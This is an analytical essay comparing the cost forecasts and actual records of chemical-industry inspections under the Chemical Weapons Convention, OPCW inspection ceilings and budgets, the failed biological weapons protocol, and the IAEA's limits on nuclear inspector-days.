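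Opponents also argued that regulation favors big companies, which already have lawyers and compliance staff. Some smaller firms didn't know whether the treaty covered them. Wayne Spears, whose company made plastic pipe fittings and employed 1,100 people, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he would delay a large expansion until he knew.

### The supporters' reply

Fred Webber of the Chemical Manufacturers Association answered that industry had tested the forms and the inspections and found them manageable. He said only about 200 US facilities would have to both file declarations and accept inspections, and most belonged to his members. He rejected the idea that he spoke only for big business, since a third of those members had annual sales below $100 million. His board had endorsed the treaty the day before, and one of the signers was a senior executive of Sterling Chemicals.

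William Reinsch of the Commerce Department expected about 2,000 plant sites to file declarations and about 40 inspections a year. He expected more than 90 percent of the sites to file a three-page form for unlisted chemicals. As Senator Joe Biden pointed out, the rules on unlisted chemicals applied to firms that produced them in bulk, not to firms that used them, so Spears had nothing to report.

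According to the RPC, supporters also argued that no reliable cost estimates existed and that the average cost of a workplace-safety or environmental inspection would be a better guide. That comparison was reasonable for the labor of escorting visitors and finding records, but it didn't necessarily imply a low figure, since Johnson had used environmental inspections to arrive at his $50,000. As Spears noted, domestic inspectors look at safety and emissions and have little interest in how a company makes its products, so the comparison leaves out most of the cost of protecting secrets.

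Staying out of the treaty would also have cost money, because members would restrict chemical trade with non-members. Webber estimated that this would affect $500 million to $600 million a year of US imports and exports. The RPC replied that the association's own upper estimate for exports was $227 million, or 0.38 percent of US chemical exports, and that American firms could eventually make the products they could no longer import. The United States joined, so neither claim was tested, but the amount of trade at risk helps explain why large exporters weren't very troubled by the cost of inspections.

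### The forecasts beside the records

The table below gives the main figures in 2025 prices, adjusted using the US consumer price index, which roughly doubled between 1997 and 2025. The last four rows show costs that companies reported after real inspections.

| Figure | What it covers | Original amount | In 2025 prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akzo trial, 1989 | Preparing for one visit | $10,000 | $26,000 |
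| Defense Department, 1993 | Preparing one large or secret site | $200,000–$500,000 | $450,000–$1.1 million |
| Dixie Chemical, 1997 | One visit | Up to $50,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| Sterling Chemicals, 1997 | Preparing for and hosting one visit | $200,000–$300,000 | $400,000–$600,000 |
| Ultramar, 1997 | A year's compliance at three refineries | Up to $500,000 | Up to $1 million |
| First seven companies, 2000 | One visit, counted in different ways | $6,000–$107,000 | $11,000–$200,000 |
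| Average, 2009 | One visit | $9,743 | $14,600 |
| Average, 2018 | One visit | $7,017 | $9,000 |
| Average, 2025 statement | One visit | $11,928 | $11,928 |

Sterling's forecast was far too high for a typical visit. Its lower figure, about $267,000 in 2009 prices, is more than the combined costs reported by all 21 plants inspected that year. Some of the gap could be due to differences in accounting, because Sterling included all its preparation and some of the companies Brock interviewed did not. But the average plant would have had to leave out about 26 times the amount it reported for its full cost to match even Sterling's lower figure.

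Dixie's estimate of $50,000 was about eight times the cost of an average visit. But it was too low for a bad case, since the highest cost reported by Brock's seven companies three years later was more than twice as much.

The Akzo trial came closest to the costs later reported. Its cost in dollars was roughly twice the later averages, but its 100 hours may have been too low. The 2025 average would pay for 211 hours at the federal pay rate, although Akzo's hours covered only preparation. Bailey's $15,000 for instrument parts can't have become a routine expense, because it is more than the average plant reported for its whole inspection.

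Ultramar seems to have based its forecast on a misunderstanding of the treaty. The company listed seven chemicals it thought it would have to report, including chlorine, ammonia and sulfuric acid. None of the seven contains carbon, so none is an organic chemical, and none is on the treaty's three lists. The United States also exempted refinery products. Ultramar's executive admitted in the same letter that the company did not thoroughly understand the treaty.

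Both sides overestimated how many companies the treaty would affect. Jesse Helms, who chaired the hearing, spoke of 3,000 to 8,000 businesses. Reinsch estimated 2,000 sites, which implied more than 1,800 declarations for unlisted chemicals, but the Commerce Department later counted 492 in a year. It also recorded 14 to 21 inspections a year instead of the predicted 40. Closures in the industry may explain part of the shortfall in declarations.

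The Office of Technology Assessment's predictions were more accurate. As it expected, interruptions to production have been rare and companies pay their own costs. Its prediction that costs would fall with practice is less clearly correct, because average costs fell by nearly 40 percent in real terms from 2009 to 2018 but then rose by about a third.

It was right that the treaty costs small firms more per employee, since a form takes about as long to fill in at a small company as at a large one. An inspection costing $12,000 comes to $60 per employee at a firm of Dixie's size and 60 cents at a firm with 20,000 employees. But an unlisted-chemicals declaration costs only about $300 a year, so the paperwork is unlikely to have put many small producers at a serious disadvantage.

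The paperwork forecasts are harder to check. The Commerce Department expected 2.5 to 9 hours per chemical. Its current figures are similar, but those current figures don't come from real filings. Kearns's hundreds of hours of searching would not appear in any official total if the company found nothing to declare. Pillsbury Madison & Sutro's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law firm's advice to its clients, predicted that the first declaration would cost the most. That is plausible, but the official estimates don't separate first declarations from later ones.

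### The inspections that never came

Many of the worst fears concerned challenge inspections, in which one country accuses another of cheating and inspectors can go to any site, declared or not. Bailey thought a foreign government might use such an inspection to spy on a drug or biotechnology company. Officials and the company would also have to negotiate access in a hurry, with less idea than in a routine inspection of what the inspectors would want to see. The accusation itself could hurt the company's reputation.

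The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the chemical industry expected challenge inspections to be rare, and that prediction has held for US plants. Brock reported that none had taken place anywhere by September 2000, and there is still no known case at a US plant. The cost to a company is therefore still unknown. Monsanto hosted a trial challenge inspection at a herbicide plant in 1990, but a trial can't show how a real accusation would affect a company's public reputation.

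The absence of challenge inspections so far limits their expected cost. Suppose there have been about 500 declared US sites for 25 years, or 12,500 site-years, without one. A common rule of thumb for events that have not yet happened puts the yearly chance for each site below 3 in 12,500, or 0.024 percent. Even at $1.1 million per inspection, the top of the Defense Department's range, the expected cost is at most about $260 per site per year. This calculation assumes that the risk will stay the same, but a serious international crisis could quickly raise it.

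Johnson's prediction that Dixie would probably lose its secrets is also largely untested. None of Brock's seven companies reported a leak, but all seven handled Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, which Dixie did not make.

### Were the fears wrong, or did lobbying change the rules?

The chemical industry changed the treaty's rules. Webber told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that his association had worked on the treaty for about 20 years and had helped to write the procedures for inspections and record-keeping. In 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto, one of the industry's leaders on the issue, had said that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". By 1997 he strongly supported the treaty, and Webber credited this change to protections that negotiators had added since 1989. The treaty's limits on visits, which by then included a yearly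 cap for many plants, also kept costs down.

Lobbying before 1993 may have made the treaty cheaper than it would otherwise have been, but it can't explain why Spears's fear in 1997 was wrong and Ultramar's was mostly wrong. The treaty had been open for signature since January 1993, so Sterling and Ultramar were predicting the cost of rules that anyone could read.

Some rules changed after the hearing. The Senate approved the treaty 74 to 26, with 28 conditions. One required a search warrant if a company refused to admit inspectors, and another barred sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. The 1998 law that put the treaty into effect let companies seek compensation from the US government for trade secrets lost through the inspectorate's staff. According to Bowman, it also exempted incidental by-products and waste streams, mainly to spare paper manufacturers.

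These changes probably saved some companies money, but they may have weakened verification. Bowman, writing for Congress, reported similar criticisms of several of these changes. Critics said the waste-stream exemption could rule out a useful way to sample without entering a production line, and that letting the President refuse inspections on national security grounds could encourage other countries to adopt a similar power.

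The Akzo trial took place under draft procedures almost four years before the treaty opened for signature, and it still cost only about $26,000 in today's money. Under almost any likely rules, the ordinary labor of a routine inspection would therefore probably have cost less than the hundreds of thousands of dollars in some forecasts. Lobbying probably mattered more for how many plants had to take part, how often inspectors came and how well companies could protect their secrets. The trial provides little evidence on those points because Akzo hosted it once, voluntarily and without foreign inspectors.

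## How have chemical firms and governments bargained over inspection frequency?

The text of the treaty is chemical companies' main protection against frequent inspections. It allows no more than two routine visits a year to an acetone plant, and no more than 20 a year in any one country across all plants that make Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals. Industry representatives helped negotiators write the inspection rules, but it isn't clear how many of these limits came from industry. Since 1997 chemical associations have argued mainly about which plants inspectors should choose and what they should do there. The number of inspections worldwide has depended more on the pandemic and on whether governments pay their dues.

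### Limits on each plant and each country

The CWC's Verification Annex sets the notice and length of a visit and limits how often inspectors may return. Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and OCPF sites can each receive at most two routine visits per calendar year. Schedule 1 facilities have no fixed number, and the OPCW decides how often to visit them based on risk. These limits do not apply to challenge inspections.

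The two-visit limit makes little difference to a US acetone plant that inspectors visit about once every 23 years. It probably serves mainly to protect a company in case inspectors keep coming back to it.

The limit on a whole country has more effect. Under Parts VIII and IX of the annex, the yearly number of visits to Schedule 3 and OCPF sites combined can't exceed three plus 5 percent of the sites that the country has declared in those categories, or 20, whichever is lower. For a country with N declared sites:

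ceiling = the lower of 3 + 0.05 × N and 20

The first expression reaches 20 when N is 340, so a country can declare more plants than that without having to accept more visits. The table shows the effect on a single plant, rounding the ceiling down to whole visits and assuming that the OPCW uses all of them and never visits a site twice in a year.

| Declared sites | Most visits per year | Share of sites visited | Average gap between visits |
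| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 3 years |
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 12.5 years |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% | 17 years |
| 546 | 20 | 3.7% | 27 years |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 50 years |

The row with 546 sites matches the last published count of inspectable US sites with unlisted chemicals. If the 5 percent rule applied without the flat limit of 20, the United States could receive 30 such visits a year. At the average cost companies now report, the ten additional visits would cost them roughly $120,000 a year in total, which is small for an industry of this size. The limit's effect on verification is more serious, because at 20 visits a year a plant in a country with 1,000 sites could go 50 years without one.

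Competing companies therefore face different odds of inspection. A plant in a country with ten declared sites can expect inspectors up to eight times as often as a similar plant in the United States. Large countries all have the same ceiling of 20 visits, so a plant's odds depend on how many sites its country has declared.

According to NACWC's *Verification*, a guide for Indian companies, India has not exceeded the flat limit of 20 visits a year to Schedule 3 and OCPF sites since 1997. It received 20 in both 2014 and 2017, and from 2012 to 2019 it received 146 of the 160 that the limit would have allowed. If the OPCW kept to the formula, India must have declared at least 340 sites in both 2014 and 2017. Visits to Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites don't count toward the limit, so India's total could reach 27 in 2013.

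In the annex, the negotiators also delayed inspections at other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) until the treaty's fourth year. India and Britain both received their first OCPF inspections in 2003.

### The British counts

Britain has well under 340 sites, so its figures can be used to test the sloping part of the formula. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero publishes how many organizations file declarations and how many inspections they receive. The figures below combine Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals.

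| Year | Declaring organizations | 3 + 5% | Inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 97 | 7.85 | 7 |
| 2019 | 90 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 2024 | 70 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 2025 | 66 | 6.3 | 3 |

From 2003 to 2025, the OPCW never made more visits in a year than the formula allowed. It made the maximum number, after rounding down, in 2015, 2019 and 2024, and half as many in 2025. From 2012 to 2019, it made about 77 percent of the visits allowed.

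The close match doesn't prove that the ceiling limited the number of inspections, because the ceiling depends on the number of plant sites and the British table counts organizations. A company with several sites appears only once in a category, while an organization that makes both kinds of chemical may appear twice. If there were three more sites in 2015 than the table's count, the ceiling was eight, and inspectors made one visit fewer than it allowed.

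As the British industry shrank, declarations in these two categories fell from 154 in 2004 to 66 in 2025, and the ceiling on visits fell from ten to six. The maximum share of sites that inspectors could visit nevertheless rose from 6.5 to 9.1 percent, because the fixed allowance of three visits was spread over fewer plants. A company that stays open while its competitors close can therefore expect more inspections, even though the country gets fewer.

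### What the chemical associations asked for

The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) is the main representative of the companies, and its members represented about 80 percent of world chemical production in 2008. In *Industry enhances cooperation with OPCW*, an ICCA interview from about 2017, René van Sloten of the European association Cefic recalls that the negotiations succeeded after industry agreed to open its plants "anytime anywhere". Van Sloten adds that industry got involved to make sure that declarations and inspections did not put an undue burden on companies.

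The treaty's text fits the second remark better than the first, since a plant with a limit of two routine visits and five days' notice isn't open to inspectors at all times. The offer may have referred to challenge inspections. The interview is also imprecise. The figure given in it for industry inspections is about 2,000, while van Sloten told governments in 2018 that there had been more than 3,600.

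ICCA wrote *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* for a 2008 conference at which governments reviewed the treaty. The council argued that routine inspections exist to build confidence, not to detect violations, and that a government that suspects cheating should request a challenge inspection instead of asking for longer or more intrusive routine visits.

The distinction between routine and challenge inspections protects companies. If a routine visit only has to confirm a declaration, inspectors have little reason to come often, take many samples or look at plants and products the company didn't declare. But the distinction also leaves suspicions to be settled by challenge inspections, which governments have been unwilling to use. No state is known to have requested one since the treaty took effect, so in practice inspectors examine plants only as closely as routine visits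 allow.

ICCA also wanted burdens to be even across countries. In 2008 it was more concerned that competitors elsewhere received too few visits than that its own members received too many. More than half of the member states had not passed the laws they needed, so some plants making unlisted chemicals were undeclared. The concentration at which a mixture had to be declared also varied by country, from 0 to 80 percent.

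For the same reason, ICCA saw an advantage in the new OCPF inspections. Plants with scheduled chemicals were mostly in the largest producing countries, whereas OCPFs were spread more widely, so inspecting OCPFs would reach countries that had hardly been inspected. Companies therefore sometimes lobbied for inspectors to visit other companies' plants rather than for fewer inspections overall.

ICCA was cautious about sampling but didn't ask for a numerical limit. It accepted sampling as one way to verify compliance and asked for flexible procedures, including for the choice of sampling points and the contents of the report, to protect trade secrets. It also complained that nobody had properly defined the rules on safety, waste or what counted as passing, but considered these problems a low priority for the time being. Inspectors now take samples at some plants with unlisted chemicals, and did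 so in one of the six British inspections of such plants in 2024 and one of the three in 2025.

### Which plants should inspectors choose?

The OPCW makes only a few hundred visits a year for thousands of sites, so how it chooses plants matters a great deal. The treaty requires it to select other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) at random, with weights that take into account equitable geographical distribution and what it knows about each site. The treaty left a third factor, proposals by member states, for governments to agree on later.

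In the 2000s the OPCW's secretariat and several Western governments wanted more inspections of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), especially the plants most suited to misuse. Their main argument was that a plant that makes small batches of many products, with corrosion-resistant reactors and good containment, might switch to a weapons chemical fairly quickly, while a factory that makes one bulk product in a continuous process is hard to convert. A government planning to cheat would also have good reason to avoid plants declared under Schedules 1 and 2, which are inspected more often.

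Some developing countries replied that the treaty ranks chemicals by risk, with Schedule 1 at the top, and that inspection numbers should follow that ranking. They also worried that a shift toward OCPFs would increase their own share of the burden. Both arguments have some force, because the schedules reflect what a plant makes now and its equipment may soon allow it to make something else.

In 2008 ICCA asked for "risk-based plant site selection criteria" and inspectors who understood the industry. Ten years later it took a different position. Van Sloten (2018), in *Statement René van Sloten on behalf of Marco Mensink*, told governments on ICCA's behalf that no plant site is inherently more relevant than another. Van Sloten argued that making chemical weapons takes political will, knowledge and resources, and that anyone who has these can convert an existing plant or build a new one.

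That argument goes too far. Van Sloten conceded that some sites might be better suited than others from an engineering and economic point of view, and an inspectorate with few visits would want to use those differences. The statement makes more sense as an objection to paperwork. Risk criteria would require companies to report more about their equipment, and ICCA wanted no change to the system unless it reduced "complexity, time or effort".

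The same statement opposed covering bio-based production and more mixtures, which could add thousands of facilities. Because the national ceiling limits inspections, most of the cost of such a change would come from declarations. A country with 500 declared sites could add another 500 without receiving any more inspections of its Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs. Each existing plant's chance of inspection would halve, while the new plants would have to start filing declarations.

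The associations did not get what they asked for in 2018 on site selection, because the OPCW now concentrates its visits on the OCPFs it considers most relevant. Whether its plant is in that group matters far more to an individual company than the number of inspections worldwide.

### From 241 inspections to 200, and perhaps back

Governments set the worldwide number of Article VI inspections when they approve the OPCW's budget. Before the pandemic, it was 241 a year. Travel restrictions then reduced visits. India had 25 inspections in 2019 and seven in 2020. Britain's plants with unlisted chemicals had four visits in total from 2020 to 2022, compared with seven in 2019 alone.

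The number of inspections did not return to 241 a year when travel resumed. The OPCW (2023) approved 200 a year for 2024 and 2025, called this temporary and expected to return to 241 in 2026. Two years later, the OPCW (2025) approved 210 for 2026 and postponed the return to 241 until 2027. The verification budget in the table also pays for work other than industry inspections, such as checking the destruction of chemical weapons.

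| Year | Planned Article VI inspections | Verification budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 200 | €32.8 million |
| 2025 | 200 | €33.9 million |
| 2026 | 210 | €33.2 million |
| 2027 | 241 | €34.2 million |

India objected to the delay. In its October 2025 statement, *Administrative and Financial Matters*, the Indian delegation to the OPCW regretted the figure of 210 inspections and argued that 241 were possible without increasing the budget in cash terms. The following month, in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, it urged the secretariat to carry out all 241 in 2027 and described this as a restoration, not an increase. The UK government agreed, welcoming the return to 241 in its *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties* and calling industry verification a cornerstone of the treaty.

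The budget figures partly support India's argument. The verification budget for 2027 is less than 1 percent larger than 2025's, yet it was meant to pay for 20 percent more inspections. Either the OPCW expected to free up inspectors from other work, or it could have afforded more than 200 visits in 2025.

A higher worldwide inspection total would also have affected India less than its companies' record suggests. With 19 visits to Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs in 2019, India was already one short of its ceiling. Even if the OPCW raised the total well above 241, most of the extra visits to such plants would have to go to other countries. India doesn't mention this in its statements, and instead appeals to the OPCW's core mandate and the 2023 decision.

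India proposed reserving the OPCW's surplus from 2024 to pay for the 241 inspections if money ran short. Dues that members pay too late for the OPCW to spend in the intended year become a surplus, which governments can assign to something else. But the 2025 decision had already suggested using the 2024 surplus to cancel an increase of about €875,000 in members' contributions for 2027, and the money might not have covered both.

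The 2027 budget in the 2025 decision was preliminary and due for review in 2026. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, took up a revised draft that autumn. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalog, *OPCW institutional documents*, lists the council's decision of 7 October 2026 on the draft budget for 2027 only by title, so it is unclear whether the revision kept the figure of 241.

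A budget shortfall in November made the figure doubtful, regardless of the revision. Deutsch reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026) that Director-General Sabrina Dallafior had told governments she had ordered every department to suspend operational activities from 1 December and to reconsider the plans for 2027. RIA Novosti put the unpaid dues at about €20 million.

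If the OPCW had spread its 210 inspections evenly over 2026, a month's suspension would cancel about 17 of them. To carry out 241 in 2027, it would then need to do almost 50 more than in 2026, without being sure of its income.

### Lobbying or money?

Nothing in this sequence points to pressure from chemical companies. The 2023 decision mentions late payments and severe inflation, the 2025 decision mentions late payments again, and neither gives the burden on industry as a reason for fewer visits. India and Britain, which both have sizable chemical industries, asked for more inspections. A government could still privately welcome a cut for the sake of its companies, but the public record shows no sign of this.

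Companies also had little reason to fight over the total number of inspections. Cutting it from 241 to 200 would save the world's chemical companies about $490,000 a year if US costs are typical. For the acetone plant, the cut would lower the expected cost of inspections by about $90 a year. New reporting requirements or a leaked process could cost companies far more, and ICCA has said most about those subjects.

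The effects of industry's lobbying are easier to find in the rules. Trade associations spent years in the negotiations, and the treaty limits the number, length and scope of routine visits in ways that suit their members. But governments with large industries also wanted a ceiling, because they would have to supply escorts for every visit and some wanted to keep foreign inspectors away from sensitive sites. Without a record of who proposed the figure of 20, nobody can attribute it to the companies alone.

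The ceilings and the budget also limit inspections in different countries. More than 80 countries have hosted industry inspections. If most of them have at least a few declared sites, the fixed allowance of three visits each comes to around 200 a year, before adding the 5 percent or any visits to Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 plants. The treaty therefore permits more inspections worldwide than governments have been paying for. In countries such as India, though, the number of inspections has been close to the ceiling, and a larger OPCW budget would not have allowed many more at Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs.

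### The protocol that drug makers opposed

When industry rejects routine visits altogether, the bargaining can end without an inspectorate, as it did for the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned biological weapons since 1975. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspectorate, with compulsory declarations, visits to randomly selected facilities and investigations of suspected violations. Brock collected the experiences of US chemical companies for this debate.

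American drug makers opposed the random visits. Their association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), argued that they would endanger trade secrets and reputations without catching cheaters. It was more willing to accept investigations if a government first presented evidence of a violation. ICCA drew a similar distinction between routine and challenge inspections, but the chemical industry accepted both kinds.

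The drug makers had some technical grounds for taking a harder line. At a chemical plant, inspectors can compare tonnes of raw material with tonnes of product. That comparison reveals little at a drug plant, because a small culture of bacteria can grow into a dangerous quantity within days. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and its operator can sterilize it before a visit. A sample might also contain the strain on which a company's product depends. An inspection could therefore put a drug company's trade secrets at greater risk than a chemical company's, and be less likely to detect cheating.

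The two industries also had different commercial interests. US chemical companies stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in trade if the United States stayed outside the CWC, while drug companies seem to have faced no comparable loss if it stayed out of the protocol.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said it could not support the text even with changes, and the negotiations collapsed. The US government cited the risk to confidential business information, which shows that officials had heard the industry's argument. But it also argued that the protocol would not improve confidence that countries were complying, and that inspections could put national security at risk, including the secrecy of US biological defense research.

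Industry probably did more to weaken the draft than to get it rejected. By 2001 negotiators had reduced the random visits to brief, cooperative ones in which the host government would largely decide what inspectors saw. If trade secrets had been the only obstacle, the US government could have asked for stronger protections, as the Senate did when it attached conditions to the CWC in 1997. Instead it rejected the whole approach, at a time when a new administration was skeptical of several other international agreements.

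Drug makers' opposition made it easier for the United States to reject the biological protocol, though their support might not have saved it, because the government had other objections. In 1997, senators who favored the CWC could cite the support of a chemical industry that had tested the inspections. Supporters of the biological protocol had no comparable industry support in the United States.

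## How much inspection must a nuclear operator accept, and who set the limit?

The standard safeguards agreement allows the IAEA up to 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year at each power reactor. For a plant that handles more than five kilograms of plutonium, the limit is at least 450. A US acetone plant, by comparison, can go decades without a visit. Governments agreed on the nuclear limits in Vienna in 1970 and 1971, after West Germany, Japan and their nuclear industries pressed for them. Since the early 2000s, the IAEA has cut routine visits in countries where it is confident that there is no secret nuclear work. In Finland, inspectors now use a fraction of the days allowed.

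### What the companies feared

Governments worried about nuclear inspectors well before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* (1997) recalls that many were "taken aback, even shocked" around 1961 by the idea of foreigners inspecting their most advanced industry at the time. They feared disruption as well as industrial and military espionage, and the exemption for nuclear-armed states added to their unease. The IAEA's first rules for inspectors therefore required a week's notice for most visits and let a state refuse any individual inspector.

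The treaty made these worries more pressing because it would put the whole civilian nuclear industry of a country like West Germany under inspection while its American, British and Soviet rivals remained exempt. The West German debate became fierce in early 1967, when the two superpowers were close to agreeing on a draft. Hughes (1967), in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, an intelligence memo for the US Secretary of State, names the president of the Federation of German Industry among those who feared losing technological benefits. Critics also expected inspectors from Communist countries to spy on Western companies. According to the memo's second page (Wilson Center Digital Archive), some thought the Soviet Union could use the treaty to hobble West German research and industry.

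It is hard to know how much of this opposition was about business. Hughes set out to separate the stated objections from the real and "largely unstated" ones, and a politician who disliked the treaty for other reasons could easily have used the espionage argument.

A secret cable from Australia's Mission to the United Nations (1968) is better evidence that companies were worried. Rolf Ramisch, a colleague of the West German ambassador, told the Australians that industry still considered industrial espionage a major concern at plants that make or process nuclear fuel. The ambassador had said it was no longer an issue. Small adjustments to the fuel could be worth a lot of money over time, and an inspector might notice them. Ramisch added that some American fuel companies shared the concern, which would mean the fear wasn't just a product of West German politics.

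Operators could also see how intrusive an inspection might become. In 1967 the IAEA first tried "resident inspection" at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York, which separated plutonium and uranium from used fuel. Fischer reports that ten inspectors helped follow ten tons of fuel through the plant. A company running such a plant commercially could have expected inspectors to be there all the time.

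Japan's main concern was equal treatment. Western Europe already had its own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, and Japan feared that the IAEA would inspect plants in Euratom countries less strictly than Japanese ones.

### What they gained in Vienna

The IAEA set up a committee, open to all its members, to write the model agreement, INFCIRC/153. The committee met from June 1970 to March 1971, and 48 states took part. The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe generally wanted extensive access for inspectors. The leading industrial states without nuclear weapons wanted a detailed technical method that would limit what inspectors needed to see.

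Much of that method came from the nuclear research center in Karlsruhe, West Germany. Its analysts treated a country's nuclear industry as a system through which material flows. If inspectors can measure what enters and leaves each part, they need to know less about what happens inside. Instruments can do some of the measuring, so fewer inspectors have to visit.

Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors on routine inspections may go only to "strategic points", which are locations chosen when the IAEA examines a plant's design, and look at the accounting and operating records. Together, the strategic points must provide all the information that safeguards normally require. If a process step is commercially sensitive, the state can ask for a separate accounting area around it, so that inspectors measure the nuclear material that crosses its boundary.

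The negotiators did not all describe this protection the same way. In *Safeguards* (1971), West Germany's representative, Ungerer, wrote that the state and the IAEA would define the strategic points jointly, while the American negotiator Myron Kratzer wrote in the same collection that the IAEA would select them. In practice, the IAEA and the state write the points into a detailed supplement to each agreement, which gives the state, but not the operator, a say.

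Other clauses address the fear that inspections will interrupt operation. The IAEA's text requires inspectors to avoid hampering or delaying the construction, commissioning or operation of a plant. They may not run equipment or give orders to staff, and must ask the operator to carry out any operation they need. Checks on international shipments may not delay the transfer or unpacking of the material. A state can also keep particularly sensitive design documents on its own premises and let the IAEA read them there.

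The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice at most others, but it may make some without warning. It must take the plant's operating schedule into account and try to minimize practical difficulties for the operator.

The industrial states also made concessions. Japan proposed that the IAEA only check whether a state was controlling its nuclear material, without verifying the state's findings. The committee rejected this, and the IAEA kept the right to make its own measurements. Inspections that verify a country's first inventory aren't limited to strategic points. If the information from routine inspections is inadequate, the IAEA can also seek a "special inspection" with wider access.

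Ungerer thought the agreement had largely dispelled the fear of discrimination. He expected what remained of it to disappear once nuclear-armed states also accepted adequate safeguards on their civilian material, as the United States and Britain had offered to do. But more than 50 years later, the nuclear-armed states still accept much less inspection than other states.

### The ceiling on inspection days

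Peter Kelly, a British negotiator, counted the number of inspections among the "seemingly insoluble problems" of the talks. The negotiators settled on a ceiling, set out in paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153, that depends on the type of plant and, except for reactors and sealed stores, on how much nuclear material the plant handles.

Inspection is measured in inspector-days (the text says "man-days"). An inspector-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours, so an hour's visit counts as a full day, and three inspectors visiting together on one day count as three. An inspector-year is 300 inspector-days.

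The amount of material, E, is the plant's inventory or its annual throughput, whichever is larger. Throughput means the material that leaves the plant in a year when it works at nominal capacity. The unit of E is the "effective kilogram", which gives more weight to material that is easier to use in a weapon:

- A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram.
- For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction.
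- For uranium between 0.5 and 1 percent, which includes natural uranium, the weight is multiplied by 0.0001.
- For uranium at 0.5 percent or below, and for thorium, the weight is multiplied by 0.00005.

A plant with no more than five effective kilograms can receive only one routine inspection a year. Above that amount, the following ceilings apply. The example plants are invented.

| Type of plant | Yearly ceiling | Example | E | Inspector-days |
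| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor or sealed store | 1/6 inspector-year | Power reactor | Not used | 50 |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium above 5% | 30 × √E days, but never below 1.5 inspector-years | Reprocessing plant that ships 4,000 kg of plutonium a year | 4,000 | 1,897 |
| Any other plant | 1/3 inspector-year + 0.4 × E days | Fuel factory that ships 500 tonnes of uranium at 4% a year | 800 | 420 |

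For the reprocessing plant, the square root of 4,000 is about 63.2, and 30 times that is 1,897 inspector-days, enough for five inspectors to be present every day of the year. The calculation leaves out the plant's uranium, which would add little. For the fuel factory, 500,000 kilograms times 0.04 squared is 800 effective kilograms. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 320 inspector-days, and a third of an inspector-year adds another 100.

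Because of the square root, a plant with four times as much plutonium has a ceiling only twice as high, so large plants face fewer inspector-days per kilogram than small ones. The 450-day minimum strengthens this effect because it applies to every plant with up to 225 effective kilograms. A laboratory with five kilograms of plutonium can receive at most one routine inspection a year, while a laboratory with six kilograms has a ceiling of 450 days.

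A similar jump occurs at 5 percent enrichment. For a factory that ships ten tonnes of uranium a year, the ceiling is 110 days if the uranium is enriched to exactly 5 percent and 450 days if it is enriched to 6 percent. Some newer reactor designs need fuel above 5 percent, so suppliers of that fuel could face considerably more inspection than makers of ordinary reactor fuel.

The ceiling protects a country more than it protects an individual operator. Kratzer explained that the IAEA can combine the allowances of all plants of the same type in a country. If a country has ten reactors, the IAEA has 500 inspection days to distribute among them, and it could use 100 at one reactor by spending less time at the others. The operator's government can ask for consultations if it sees "undue concentration on particular facilities", but the agreement sets no fixed limit for a single reactor. Most chemical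 plants are better protected in this respect, because each has its own yearly limit.

The ceiling also covers only routine inspections. Special inspections, visits to check a plant's design, and checks on a country's first inventory do not count toward it. Paragraph 78 requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards, so the agency should not use the full allowance unless it has to.

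### Who set the limit?

Formally, the governments on the committee set the limit and the IAEA's Board of Governors approved it. Ungerer listed the limit among the guarantees that mattered most to countries with large nuclear industries, and Kratzer wrote of a "widespread desire" to specify the pattern and length of inspections. Neither said who had proposed the numbers.

At least one industry representative, Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, attended much of the committee's work. He wrote that his views were close to those of his friends in Japanese industry and government. He argued that sending inspectors was only one way to verify an agreement and that occasional human observation might not be the most reliable. Imai was pleased with most of the result but had doubts about the paragraphs on inspection frequency, which he thought might have been different if the committee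 had had more time.

West Germany and Japan had a strong bargaining position because both made clear that they would not ratify the treaty until they knew exactly what inspections they would have to accept. An agreement without the two countries whose nuclear industries caused the most concern would have been worth much less, especially to the Soviet Union. The United States had already adopted some of West Germany's suggestions in the treaty draft, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary of *The President's Trip to Germany* (1967), a US background paper.

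They used this position again after 1971. Fischer reports that Euratom's members wanted their own inspectorate to apply the safeguards and the IAEA to make only spot checks. The IAEA refused. Under the compromise signed in 1973, both bodies inspect, and a protocol coordinates their work. Japan obtained similar terms on condition that it built a national inspection system as effective and independent as Euratom's. The IAEA's negotiators justified these arrangements on technical grounds. Fischer calls this a "convenient fiction" because the real purpose was to secure ratification.

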